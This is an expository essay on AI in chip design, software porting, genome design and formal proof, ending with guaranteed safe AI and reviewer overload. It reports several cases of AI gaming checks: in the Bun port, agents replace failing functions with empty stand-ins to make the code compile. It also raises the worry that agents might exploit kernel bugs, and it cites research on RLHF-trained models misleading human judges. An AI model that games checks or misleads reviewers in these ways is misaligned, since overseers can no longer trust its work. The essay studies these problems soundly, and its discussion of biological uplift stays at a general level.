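Suppose one instruction in five makes the program jump and every other instruction takes one cycle. If each jump wastes two cycles, the processor averages 1.4 cycles per instruction. If each jump wastes one, it averages 1.2 and is about 17% faster at the same clock rate. But wasting only one cycle means fitting more work into a single cycle, which might force a slower clock. The agent took both versions to a layout and found that the one-cycle version could match the other's clock rate.

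After 12 hours, the agent had a layout for VerCore that ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation, 7.5% below the target. VerCore scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard speed test, which Krishna and colleagues compare to an Intel Celeron from 2011. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* notes that nobody had manufactured VerCore, so the comparison is between a simulated chip and a commercial one. The layout follows the rules of an academic design kit rather than a real factory process, and VerCore has no caches, the small fast memories that most processors rely on.

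Krishna and colleagues report mistakes the agent made. Verilog describes circuits whose parts all work at once, but the models sometimes read it like an ordinary program that runs line by line. The agent once wrongly concluded that fewer lines of dependent code would make the circuit faster. Another time, it missed its clock target and began making major changes to the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. Such errors were eventually corrected using timing reports from the layout tools.

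The specification also contained more expertise than its length suggests. Without its limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled jumps much worse. The team evidently learned this by trying, and the 12 hours don't include the time they spent refining the 219 words. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced human architects will remain critical, and Tom's Hardware reports their estimate that a production-ready chip would still need five to ten experts.

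Verkor keeps the details of its agent secret, so outsiders can't rerun the experiment. *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, a preprint by Hsu, an author with no affiliation, offers some independent support. It describes an agent that took a similar processor to a layout on one workstation with an ordinary consumer subscription. The processor reached 1.50 to 1.55 GHz with the same academic kit. The speeds aren't strictly comparable, because Hsu's processor uses the basic RISC-V instructions, which lack the multiplication that VerCore supports. Still, the result makes Verkor's claim easier to believe and its secret methods seem less essential.

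### More ambitious designs, with longer instructions

Some people in the industry objected that the models behind Design Conductor had probably seen open-source RISC-V processors in training. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) calls this objection "specious", but the newer designs it describes are a better answer.

The largest design is VerTQ, a circuit for TurboQuant, which compresses the data that a language model keeps in memory while it writes. Google announced TurboQuant on 24 March 2026, and Verkor knew of no existing hardware for it. Using an updated harness and models from April, the agent produced a design in about 80 hours. The design targets an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture. Engineers can test a design on an FPGA without paying for masks, the stencils a factory uses to print a circuit. A set of masks can cost over $30 million.

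People made many of the decisions about VerTQ in advance. They suggested where the circuit should sit, chose the clock rate, number format and compression settings, and provided a software version of TurboQuant to check against. They also told the agent not to handle errors. Krishna and colleagues suggest using VerTQ in cars, drones and robots, but someone would have to reconsider the instruction about errors first.

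Credit for some of the other designs is less clear than it looks. The agent built an encryption circuit for an FPGA and then a version for a custom chip, and the paper says it "chose significantly different designs." But a person had made the main architectural choice. The printed instructions included a warning that the FPGA version of a key component would be too slow on the custom chip, and a direction to divide the component into many pipeline stages. The agent still had to work out how to do this, which is a substantial job.

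People also changed the goal partway through. They first asked for a floating-point adder running at 500 MHz, then switched to another FPGA and asked for 800 MHz. The agent reached 896 MHz. They wrote several pages of instructions for a fourth design, which added a feature to an existing network switch. "Fully autonomously" in this paper seems to mean that the agent did all the engineering between instructions.

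Krishna and colleagues now call human review "the major bottleneck". The only remedy they have found is for designers to think through the main constraints beforehand, which moves human work to the start of the project without removing it. Their first paper predicted that teams would soon take the most complex chips to tape-out in 3 to 6 months, six times faster than today. By the formula for partial automation, that would require cutting at least five sixths of the present time, which won't happen if people still need months to review what the agent did.

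### The processor that a factory did make

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues described an AI-designed processor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It was manufactured, ran at 300 MHz, started Linux, and performed about as well as an Intel 80486SX from 1991. Tom's Hardware overlooks this processor when it writes that no AI-designed chip exists in physical silicon.

The system behind it didn't use a language model or read a specification. It learned the processor's logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs. For each output bit, it starts by guessing that the answer is always 0 or always 1. If the examples disagree, it splits the problem on one input bit, xᵢ:

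F(x) = (1 − xᵢ) · F(x with xᵢ = 0) + xᵢ · F(x with xᵢ = 1).

For a circuit that outputs 1 if either a or b is 1, the system can first split the examples by the value of a. When a = 1, the output is always 1, so the system can stop there. When a = 0, the output varies, so it splits again on b and recovers the whole circuit correctly. A real processor has far too many input bits for this to work directly, so the system merges branches that behave the same way to keep their number manageable.

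Random examples can miss rare mistakes. If a branch is wrong on one input in a million, a million random examples will miss the error about 37% of the time, and ten million will miss it about 0.005% of the time. Processors need to be much more reliable than that. Cheng and colleagues note that Intel tested the Pentium 4 on a billion programs of 10,000 instructions each, or ten trillion instructions in all.

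The system designed the processor in under five hours, while a comparable human design took about 5,000 hours of labour. The thousandfold saving in "design cycle" that Cheng and colleagues claim is too high, because ten engineers could share those 5,000 hours. The method needs a source of correct outputs, so people must already have defined exactly how the processor should behave. To get a faster 600 MHz version, the researchers had to give the system information about the inner workings of a two-stage pipeline.

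The Chinese system therefore automated less of the design than Verkor's agent, but its processor passed a test that VerCore hasn't undergone. In both cases, people chose what to build. They also did so in *ArchAgent* (2026), which uses AlphaEvolve to improve processor designs inside a simulator. AlphaEvolve could rewrite any file in the simulator, but the researchers restricted it to one component, the rule that decides which data to remove when a cache is full.

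### Cadence's "Level 5"

At the Computex trade show in 2026, Cadence, which sells chip design software, announced what it called the industry's first fully autonomous virtual design engineer, with "Level-5 autonomy". According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Cadence unveils Autonomous Virtual Engineer for chip design* (2026), the agent writes circuit descriptions, plans tests, runs simulations and fixes bugs, and can shorten a five-week verification cycle to less than a day.

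According to the same announcement, engineers inspect and guide the agent "as needed" and supervise its results. People don't intervene at all at Level 5 of King's scale, so Cadence's agent sounds more like Level 3, where people set the objective and the boundaries. The outside endorsement comes from NVIDIA, which is a customer but also supplies the models and the secure environment the agent runs in.

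The announcement gives a figure for speed, over 40 times faster, but none for accuracy. A useful test would give the agent and a human team the same designs with known bugs, then count how many bugs each missed and how many hours engineers spent checking the agent's work. *A3D* (2026) gives good reason for such a test. It describes a system for designing specialised circuits that splits the work among specialist agents, on the premise that language models still produce false information, take shortcuts and lose track of long inputs.

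### Porting Bun in eleven days

Software is easier to test than a chip, and companies can repair it after release. Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. It had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory errors kept crashing it. Rust, another language, prevents many of these errors before a program can run.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner moved all of Bun to Rust with Claude in 11 days in May. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and the work cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have taken a year.

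That estimate may understate how long the engineers would take. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite expected to take nine months can take over two years, because the original program keeps gaining features that the new one must also have. An 11-day rewrite mostly avoids this problem.

Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, read the resulting guide, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for faults, and another made corrections. For most of the 11 days he watched the results and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

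Within minutes, agents sharing the same files were running commands that interfered with one another's work. Later, when Sumner asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. They also wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

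He couldn't have read all of the new version's roughly 780,000 lines, which would take 1,300 hours at ten lines a minute. He relied instead on Bun's existing tests, which contain over a million separate checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. Once they all passed on every platform, he confirmed that none had been skipped, tried the program himself and merged the code.

These tests are good evidence that the new Bun behaves like the old one, but weaker evidence that it is free of bugs, since the old Bun had the same tests and still crashed. The Rust compiler helps with memory errors, but about 4% of the new code is in sections it can't fully protect. After the merge, Sumner's team ran 11 rounds of security review using Claude and started testing Bun's parsers with random inputs around the clock. That led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

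Some outside evidence also comes from Willison (2026), who looked inside Anthropic's Claude Code on 19 July and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. He concluded that the new version was already running on millions of devices, although Bun's developers hadn't yet officially released it. So Anthropic trusted the port enough to give it to its own customers.

### Genomes that worked in the laboratory

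Biological design has no equivalent of Bun's test suite. A genome language model learns patterns in DNA much as an ordinary language model learns patterns in text, and it can write new sequences, but nobody can yet tell from the sequence alone whether a new genome will work.

In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, Merchant, King and colleagues (2025) gave the model Evo a stretch of DNA that provided the context for a function they wanted. Evo then generated new genes likely to have related functions, a process they compare to autocomplete. The researchers tested the genes in experiments.

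*Phage Therapy in Plant Disease Management*, a review article, describes how researchers also used Evo models to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers based the genomes on a well-known phage of *E. coli*. Sixteen of the new phages were viable, and several were fitter than natural ones. According to the review, these were the first viable phage genomes generated by AI.

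The models wrote the sequences, but people chose the starting virus, made the DNA and ran the experiments. Without this laboratory work, the researchers could not have known which of the plausible sequences were viruses.

### Why a design takes more checking than a proof

Once Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the theorem needs no further testing. A simulation is a weaker check, partly because it usually covers only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. The sorting networks in *Infinity Machine* had 31 inputs, so a program could try every combination of zeros and ones. But Verkor's adder takes two 32-bit numbers, which gives 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, and Verkor's agent tested 918,000 cases, or about one pair in 20 trillion.

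The agent included the kinds of cases that usually cause trouble, so the test was better than that fraction suggests. Cheng and colleagues note that engineers with a formal specification can also prove that a circuit is right for every input. But such a proof covers only the logic, so it doesn't show that a factory can make the chip or that the chip will work when hot.

Krishna and colleagues report a simulated speed of 3.2 GHz for their encryption circuit on a custom chip, but the simulation assumes typical transistors, and some manufactured transistors are slower. They tested VerTQ with only 64 tokens of context because they had too few servers, and say that more computing power could allow samples of around 32,000 tokens.

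In some designs, it isn't clear what counts as a mistake. VerTQ uses less precise arithmetic than the software it imitates, so its answers differ slightly. The agent had to investigate whether each difference came from a bug or a reasonable compromise. Most came from compromises, but one came from a faulty formula for calculating exponentials, which the agent replaced. A person who wanted to use the chip would have to decide whether the remaining differences mattered for their use.

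After the simulations, someone has to build the design and measure how it performs. Regulators also have to approve medicines, aircraft and other products that can kill people. AI can prepare much of the evidence, but it can't make cells grow faster or take legal responsibility for an aircraft. These steps will limit how much AI speeds up engineering for some time, delaying better medicines but also, reassuringly, weapons.

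### Could these tools help someone build a weapon?

The common fear that AI will lower the skill needed to make biological or chemical weapons covers two different risks. A chatbot might guide a novice through laboratory work that once took years of training. Or a design tool might help people who already have that training make something more dangerous than they could have designed alone.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about novices. It reports a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that stood in for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the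 other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that would normally block some requests.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

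The main result was that AI made no detectable difference. It might have helped with growing cells, but that difference was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The main result is very imprecise because so few people finished the core tasks. It is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from these models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is plausible.

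People disagree about how far the results of a trial of mid-2025 models apply to newer ones. Those who find the trial reassuring can point to the skills participants lacked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show someone how to handle cells. Models had beaten experts on written biology tests, yet the people using them rarely finished the work. Better answers to written questions won't necessarily help more people finish.

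But other obstacles look temporary. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, but Hong and colleagues say that newer systems for biology make significantly fewer such errors. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and people may get better at using these tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and they did not test AI connected to automated laboratory equipment. I think the worried side has the stronger argument, at least about how much reassurance the trial offers.

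The trial was also easier than the real task in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they could practise each skill separately. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and do everything in sequence, so the low completion rates are more reassuring.

A trial of novices can't show how much design tools would help an expert. Experts don't need a chatbot to teach them how to grow cells, but a better design could help them straight away. The phage researchers, who had the laboratory skills that most of the novices lacked, turned a model's sequences into 16 working viruses. Those viruses infect bacteria, and the result doesn't show that anyone could do the same with a virus that infects people.

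## Can a machine's check take the place of a human one?

A machine can already check the steps of a long proof better than people can. People still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted, or whether a specification describes the real world. These judgements get harder as the work gets longer.

Human checking has its own limits. After Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and said they were "99% sure" it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales decided that only a machine could settle the matter, and his project to check the proof by computer ran from January 2003 to August 2014.

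### What a kernel guarantees

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, it has confirmed that the formal statement follows from the assumptions by Lean's rules. Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the kernel, including code from language models, "untrusted search", because the kernel will reject a bad result wherever it came from.

A check by a proof assistant's kernel is a strong guarantee, but a theorem can pass it and still mislead people. In past cases, the formal statement was not the intended one, its definitions were wrong, the proof used an extra assumption, or the kernel had a bug.

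Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a bad statement in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard wrote a Lean version that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, his version is false, and Lean will reject any proof of it.

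But the opposite statement, that a solution exists, now has a one-line proof, which the kernel would correctly accept. An AI system that had to prove or disprove this version could therefore report a formally verified counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, even though the theorem is true.

Anyone who knows Lean and some number theory would spot this mistake in seconds. Other mismatches take more work to find. Buzzard counts 290 of OpenAI's October results that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume that it proved the conjecture.

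A statement can also look right but depend on a bad definition. Suppose a file defines a prime as a number divisible only by 1 and itself, without requiring that it be greater than 1. Then "1 is prime" is a theorem. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files to show what such tricks can do. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one that 1 is prime. Three of the files use altered definitions or types and pass every automated check, including one by a separate kernel written in another programming language. The only way to catch them is to read the statement and the definitions behind it.

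Checking the definitions behind a formal statement can take a lot of reading. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He thinks Axiom's proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

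A proof of the classification of finite simple groups is some evidence that its definitions are correct. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a list, so a faulty definition that left a group out would probably make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a proof would not reveal a definition that let too many groups onto the list or made "simple" too narrow, because either mistake would make the theorem easier to prove.

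Extra assumptions are easier to find, because Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem uses. An axiom is a statement that Lean's kernel accepts without proof. Users can add their own, and a single false one can ruin everything built on it. For example, anyone who assumes 0 = 1 can prove that every number is 0 by multiplying both sides by that number. According to a discussion archived by the Lean community (2026), the command exposed placeholder axioms in a library called LeanCert in February 2026, and one of them was false. Other results in the library depended on these axioms, including a bound on the logarithm of 2. Johan Commelin, a mathematician who works on Lean, concluded that people combining AI with formal proof should aim to use only Lean's three standard axioms.

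A bug in the kernel is the most alarming of these problems, because the kernel is the part everyone trusts. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add 1 when it's odd, you eventually reach 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that both Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the "disproof".

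The disproof was wrong because it exploited a bug in how Lean's kernel handled one complicated type of definition. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but according to release notes from Lean (2026), Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit both Lean's bug and an unrelated bug in Nanoda. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short proof of a contradiction. The developers say they had a fix ready an hour after his report, as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

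People usually defend against such bugs by running several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another written in a different language. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in a trillion. But that calculation assumes the mistakes are accidental, so it doesn't apply when someone is searching for a proof that fools both, as Kumar was.

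Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding kernel bugs in 2026. People began to worry that an agent might look for such a bug instead of doing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has never seen an agent try this unprompted. He still thinks the real fix is a verified checker, which comes with a proof that it will never accept a false theorem.

### How people checked the Riemann proof

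All of these problems mattered in November, when Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code with hardly any explanation. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the archive contained 175,187 files, about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. At ten lines a minute, one person would need about 14 years of full-time work to read its 17 million lines.

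People did read the statement, which is very short. Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, already contained it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described that work more than a year before the proof appeared. In ordinary notation, it says:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The even negative numbers are the trivial zeros. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no finite value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value at every point, so Mathlib has to assign one. A detail like this can turn a famous conjecture into a different statement, and experts in both Lean and number theory had examined it.

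The definition that Alpöge's proof had to satisfy came from Mathlib, so he didn't write it himself. He could still have altered his copy, so volunteers compared the Mathlib files in his archive with the official ones and found them byte-for-byte identical. They also put the official statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem was exactly that statement.

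Next, the code had to compile, which is difficult for proofs of this size. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could check the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the library themselves and got the same export, a plain record of the proof's steps. Such a record can't run any code, so even a malicious program in Alpöge's files couldn't have interfered with the checkers that read the export.

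Xataka reports that Nanoda accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Maier adds that lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron also accepted it. Breitner had just created con-leche. He had spent part of the summer directing Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, but that checker was too slow. Con-leche and con-ron each have a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false theorem. These two are the best answer to the July bug, although users still have to trust set theory and the computer.

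On 21 November, a day after the release, the people behind Lean and Mathlib wrote in the Lean community blog post *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" in the proof. They certified the statement and proof of the classical hypothesis, which concerns a single function.

Alpöge had claimed more than that. His library contains four further theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. The joint statement doesn't mention these theorems, but a public log kept by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, covers them. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that both comparison tools matched all five main theorems to their intended statements. However, mathematicians often use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for wider families of functions, which the proof doesn't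 cover.

The joint statement also listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, slightly before that check had finished. According to Maier's account of the following morning, the kernel had accepted every file individually but was still running over the complete export. Parts of the official comparison run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, hadn't finished either. Four other kernels had already accepted the whole export, so this matters much less than it would if the official kernel were the only one.

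Michael Rubinstein at Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science. Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That is right about the steps, but everyone still relies on human readers to confirm that the formal statement is correct. James Maynard made the same reservation on the day of the release, in a press report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. He still put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99 percent, about as confident as the Kepler referees were after four years.

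### Knowing that a proof is right without knowing what it is

Buzzard, who helped verify the result, told the Hindustan Times that mathematicians were in a ridiculous situation. They know the proof is correct, he said, "but we just don't know what the proof is".

A partial precedent dates from 2020, when Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist, asked the Lean community to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved but that he still had some doubts about. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), Commelin's team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. But they wrote the Lean code themselves, starting from an argument that Scholze could explain, and Scholze described Lean as an assistant for finding a way through the jungle. With the Riemann proof, people got the finished code first and have to work backwards to the ideas.

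A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Thousands of published results have the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then so is X", and a correct proof of the hypothesis would establish X in every case. For this purpose, it is enough that the proof assistant's kernel accepts the proof.

A mathematician who wants to extend the proof to a wider family of functions needs to know which steps depend on special features of Dirichlet's functions and which would work elsewhere. The kernel confirms that each step is valid but doesn't show which steps depend on those features. OpenAI's quasi-Riemann result came with a 199-page paper, also written by AI, and by 19 October human experts had worked out the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The paper frustrated its readers but gave them a starting point.

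International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by December no journal had published a complete, readable account of the proof. This could cost Alpöge the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize, which the institute considers awarding only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the rules come from "a pre-AI era", and the institute hadn't decided what to do. General acceptance, which used to imply that a number of people had followed the argument, may now mean that mathematicians trust the software.

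### The worth of an accepted answer

Most AI work never reaches a kernel. Another model or a person checks it instead, and both make mistakes. The formula for repeated attempts applies to a verifier that accepts every right answer, but real checkers reject some. Let s be the share of right answers that the checker accepts. As before, p is the share of candidates that are right, and f is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts.

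Out of N candidates, pN are right and the checker accepts psN of them. The other (1 − p)N are wrong, and it accepts (1 − p)fN of those. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 5% of candidate answers are right, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 500 are right, and the checker accepts 450 of them. It also accepts 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones. Only 450 of the 925 accepted answers, or about 49%, are right, even though the checker is correct at least 90% of the time on both right and wrong answers.

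Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are p to 1 − p, here 1 to 19. Acceptance multiplies these odds by s/f, where s is the chance that the check accepts a right answer and f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Here s/f is 18, so the odds become 18 to 19. Lowering f would improve them much more than raising s from 0.9 to 1, which would barely change them.

| Check, when 5% of candidates are right | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
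|---|---|
| One checker, s = 0.9 and f = 0.05 | 49% |
| The same checker, but f = 0.0025 | 95% |
| Two such checkers (f = 0.05) with independent mistakes | 94% |
| Two checkers, where the second accepts half of the errors that got past the first | 63% |
| One checker, after f has risen to 0.2 | 19% |

A second check is very valuable if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Two copies of the same model, or two models trained on much the same text, will probably miss some of the same errors, and then the second check adds little. This is a good reason to include a person or a very different program among the checkers.

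A proof assistant's kernel lets almost no invalid proof steps through. But people also need to know whether the formal statement matches the question they asked, and the chance of missing a mismatch depends on how carefully someone compares the two.

### When the specification has to describe the world

Engineers have been proving things about software for decades. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that this used to cost ten times as much as writing the program, so it was worthwhile only for critical systems. AI is quickly reducing that cost. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. The translation passed the library's tests, and the AI proved it correct.

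Here "correct" means exactly what the theorem proves: for any data smaller than one gigabyte, at every compression level, compressing the data and then decompressing the result returns the original. That is the most important property of a compression program, but a program that left the data unchanged would have it too. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is smaller or that the program is fast. It also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that the compressor never produced, which attackers are quite likely to send.

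People can prove more theorems to cover these cases, but they have to think of the cases first. Symbolic Software (2026) reports six vulnerabilities in cryptographic software from CE Labs, a company that uses formal verification. The two worst were in a library used by the messaging app Signal. One of them was the reuse of a number that should be used only once, which can expose encrypted messages. Symbolic Software says CE Labs later merged its fixes word for word, but this account is one side of a bitter dispute and doesn't establish which faults were in code the proofs covered.

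AI can write the specifications as well. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that studies a program, decides what should be true of it, and tries to prove that, with almost no human labour. On three real programs it produced more than 1,200 theorems and found genuine bugs in a drone's autopilot. An engineer can confirm each bug, so the bugs are useful whoever wrote the specification. The theorems are less reassuring until someone reads them, because they may all be true and still leave out a property the drone needs to stay in the air.

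Physical machines add a further difficulty, because a proof about them needs assumptions about the world. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at speed v, takes time t to react, and brakes with deceleration a. It stops within a distance

d = vt + v²/(2a).

A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, stops in 0.7 metres. An engineer could prove that it never hits a person standing still if it always starts braking at least that far away. If spilled water reduces the deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 2.2 metres to stop. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to a dry floor. Verkor's simulated chips similarly depend on assumptions about transistors.

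### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose using proofs like the robot's to make AI systems themselves safe. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The model can include uncertainty, and the guarantee can be a probability, such as at most one collision in a million hours.

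Some researchers argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for very capable systems. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million cases, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble the cases the system will meet later, and nobody can promise that for a system that does new things. A proof can cover every case in a mathematical model at once.

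One version of the idea works much like Lean. A powerful AI that nobody trusts proposes an action together with a proof that the action is safe, and a much simpler gatekeeper checks the proof before allowing the action. People then don't have to understand the powerful AI or know its goals.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. Nobody has a model of the human body detailed enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless. Even with perfect equations, people couldn't get the measurements of the starting conditions that they would need. Dickson also doubts that AI will become good enough to fix these problems before the dangers arrive.

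Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She and other supporters don't claim absolute certainty about the world, and they don't think every use needs a complete model of it. A model can be deliberately cautious. In the warehouse, engineers could assume that the floor is always wet. The robot would then have to slow from 2 metres per second to about 1.1 to stop within the same 0.7 metres, but the guarantee would still hold after a spill. Engineers already build bridges and aircraft with cautious models and safety margins.

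This reply works well for warehouse robots, power grids and other machines with well-understood physics. It is much weaker for AI systems that do research or talk to people. No equation predicts what a reader will do with a paragraph of advice, and there is no agreed formal definition of harm. A model cautious enough to cover everything a person might do would rule out nearly everything the system could say.

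A stronger safety proof does little to reduce the overall risk once most of that risk comes from the model the proof relies on. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of serious harm is at most ε if the model is right, and the chance that the model leaves out something important is δ. The overall chance of harm could then be as high as about ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the total is about 1%, almost all of it from what the model may leave out. Making ε a thousand times smaller would still leave the total at about 1%.

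Supporters suggest watching for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a safe fallback when they appear. A robot can do that because it can stop, but a system that has already released a microbe or published a method for making one has no safe fallback.

AI may well make the proofs easy to produce. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* describes a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, 7,141 of them in Lean, for testing whether models can write code that provably meets a specification. AI could also help people write world models, which would answer part of Dickson's objection. But someone would have to check those models, and Axiom's 5,600 lines of definitions are for one theorem in pure mathematics, where everyone agrees on what the words mean. I think guaranteed safe AI is promising for narrow systems and that its supporters have a good answer to most complaints about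 the effort it requires. They don't yet have a convincing way to check a world model that is too big for people to read.

### Overloaded and less expert reviewers

If proofs and designs arrive faster than people can understand them, human checking gets worse even if the checkers are as good as before, most simply because they lack time. The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025) reports a claim by Harmonic that in software and many other technical fields, people already spend longer verifying AI-generated work than creating it. Harmonic sells automatic checking, so this isn't neutral evidence. But peer review was under strain anyway. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025, over twice as many as in 2020.

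The checker described earlier passed 925 answers, of which 450 were right. Suppose experts who read carefully accept 95% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones. About 98% of what they publish will be right. If they have to rush, they might accept 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and only 74% of what they publish will be right. These numbers are invented, but they show how rushed reading could make about a quarter of a literature wrong.

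Formal proof can replace some human checking. De Moura says that when strangers write to Terence Tao claiming to have proved a conjecture, Tao tells them to check the proof in Lean first. This works well for checking whether the steps are valid, and it saves experts a great deal of reading. It doesn't help with checking the paper's prose, its claims of novelty or its choice of definitions.

AI errors may also become harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, a standard method, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 points for programming. In the formula, this is a rise in f. The models were weak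 by today's standards and the judges were short of time, so these figures may not hold for stronger models or reviewers with more time. The direction is still worrying, because training a system on what reviewers accept also rewards the errors they miss.

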